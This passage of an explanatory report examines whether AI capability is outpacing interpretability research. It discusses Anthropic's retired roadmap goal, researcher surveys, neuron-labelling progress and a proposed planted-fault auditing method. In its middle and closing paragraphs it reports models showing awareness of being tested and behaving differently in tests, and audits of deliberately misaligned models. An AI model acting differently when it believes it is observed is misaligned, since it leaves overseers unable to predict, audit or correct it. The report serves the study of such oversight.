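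Anthropic's later published commitments are less demanding. The May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal of systematically assessing the company's models by 1 October. Anthropic promised to include interpretability findings in these assessments, check its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned, and publish the results. It set no target for how many problems interpretability should catch.

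On 19 October, Anthropic retired that goal from its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* while it considered which goals work best for alignment. It had met part of the goal. Interpretability had become an important part of the assessments, and all the recent system cards included interpretability evidence. Anthropic had also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". The goals that still have dates concern security, misuse investigations, monitoring of internal work, and policy. None is about interpretability, though the public roadmap leaves out some material that employees can read.

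Retiring a goal is not the same as failing to meet it, and Anthropic says in the roadmap that it tries not to weaken goals simply because it cannot carry them out. But its schedule for capability remains in place, while its schedule for understanding is no longer visible. Anthropic still thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the work the company expects to be doing consistently by then.

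The company's own results suggest it has not reached Amodei's goal. Its verbalizer missed about three-quarters of the turns in which Claude Mythos Preview openly mentioned being tested. Anthropic uses several tools together, but awareness that the model has already stated should be among the easier things to detect. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress-testing of alignment, wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard", according to Axios, and that keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. This implies that existing interpretability tools were not yet good enough.

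Anthropic has less than four weeks left to meet Amodei's goal if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or almost 13 months if it means by the end of the year. Its models are now improving about twice as fast as they were for most of the period before he set the goal.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys give a rough idea of whether researchers expect the gap to close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices. The survey defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision was right. Of the 912 who answered, only 20 per cent gave it better than even odds. The median answer was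 "unlikely", defined as a 10 to 40 per cent chance.

Respondents also thought there was about an even chance that at least some of the best systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The two answers can't simply be read as a forecast of slow progress, because the questions differ in more than the date. The 2028 question was about typical systems and what users can know, while a single trustworthy system would be enough to satisfy the 2043 question.

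AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey series, carried out its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business newspaper, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that researchers' forecasts have moved earlier. The year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest.

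Comparing the surveys gives an estimate of the lag that researchers expect. In 2023 they gave even odds to each of two events: some systems giving trustworthy explanations by 2043, and machines outdoing people at everything by 2047. On average, then, they did not expect explanations to come last. If opinion about explanations has not changed since, the order reverses in the later survey, with machines outdoing people in 2042, a year before the explanations. That difference is too small to mean anything, because the answer "even chance" covered everything from 40 to 60 per cent.

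The dates also depend heavily on the question. In the latest survey, the 50 per cent date was 2042 for the automation of every task but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies, who know the newest models best, are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. The surveys are good evidence that most researchers did not expect users to know an AI system's true reasons any time soon, but weak evidence about whether the gap is widening.

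### Which kinds of growth the evidence supports

If understanding means a complete explanation, the gap is growing by almost any measure. In January 2026, the largest network that the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, while the models in use have billions or trillions. GPT-2 XL still has no complete explanation after seven years, so that lag is growing too. Each more capable model that companies release widens the gap. Dean Ball, who is sympathetic to interpretability, wrote in Hyperdimensional in October 2026 that it was "very far from being solved", even when discussing Cammarata's good news.

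On the looser standard of labelling parts, the evidence points the other way. The share of labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL rose from a few percent to about 70 percent. Even if much of that rise came from a change of standard, nobody has suggested that people know less about the network than they did in 2023, which contradicts TechRadar's description of human understanding of AI as shrinking. Newer models aren't always harder to label either, since Qwen3-32B has a larger share of parts with one main job than GPT-2 XL does. On this standard the lag seems to have become shorter, while the number of parts without a clear job has grown.

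Neither result settles whether people are getting worse at predicting and changing the behaviour of the newest models, which is what matters most for safety. Anthropic's tools now detect unwritten reasoning that nobody could have read in 2023, and its researchers have used them to trace a fault to its cause in the training data. But by Anthropic's own scoring, awareness of being tested influenced Mythos 5.2 in a larger share of test conversations than it did Mythos 5.1, and a model that behaves differently in tests is harder to predict. Capability is also improving faster than before at Anthropic, and there is no comparable figure for how fast understanding is improving.

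Companies could measure whether the gap is growing by planting the same kinds of fault in each new model and giving auditors the same time and tools to find them. A fall in the success rate from one model to the next would mean that the auditors were falling behind, and a second group with the newest tools would show how much those tools had helped. To detect a real fall from 80 to 50 per cent with reasonable confidence, a company would need about 40 faults in each model, far more than the handful of planted-fault exercises that Anthropic has described. With only 10 faults per model, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 8 versus 5 about one time in three.
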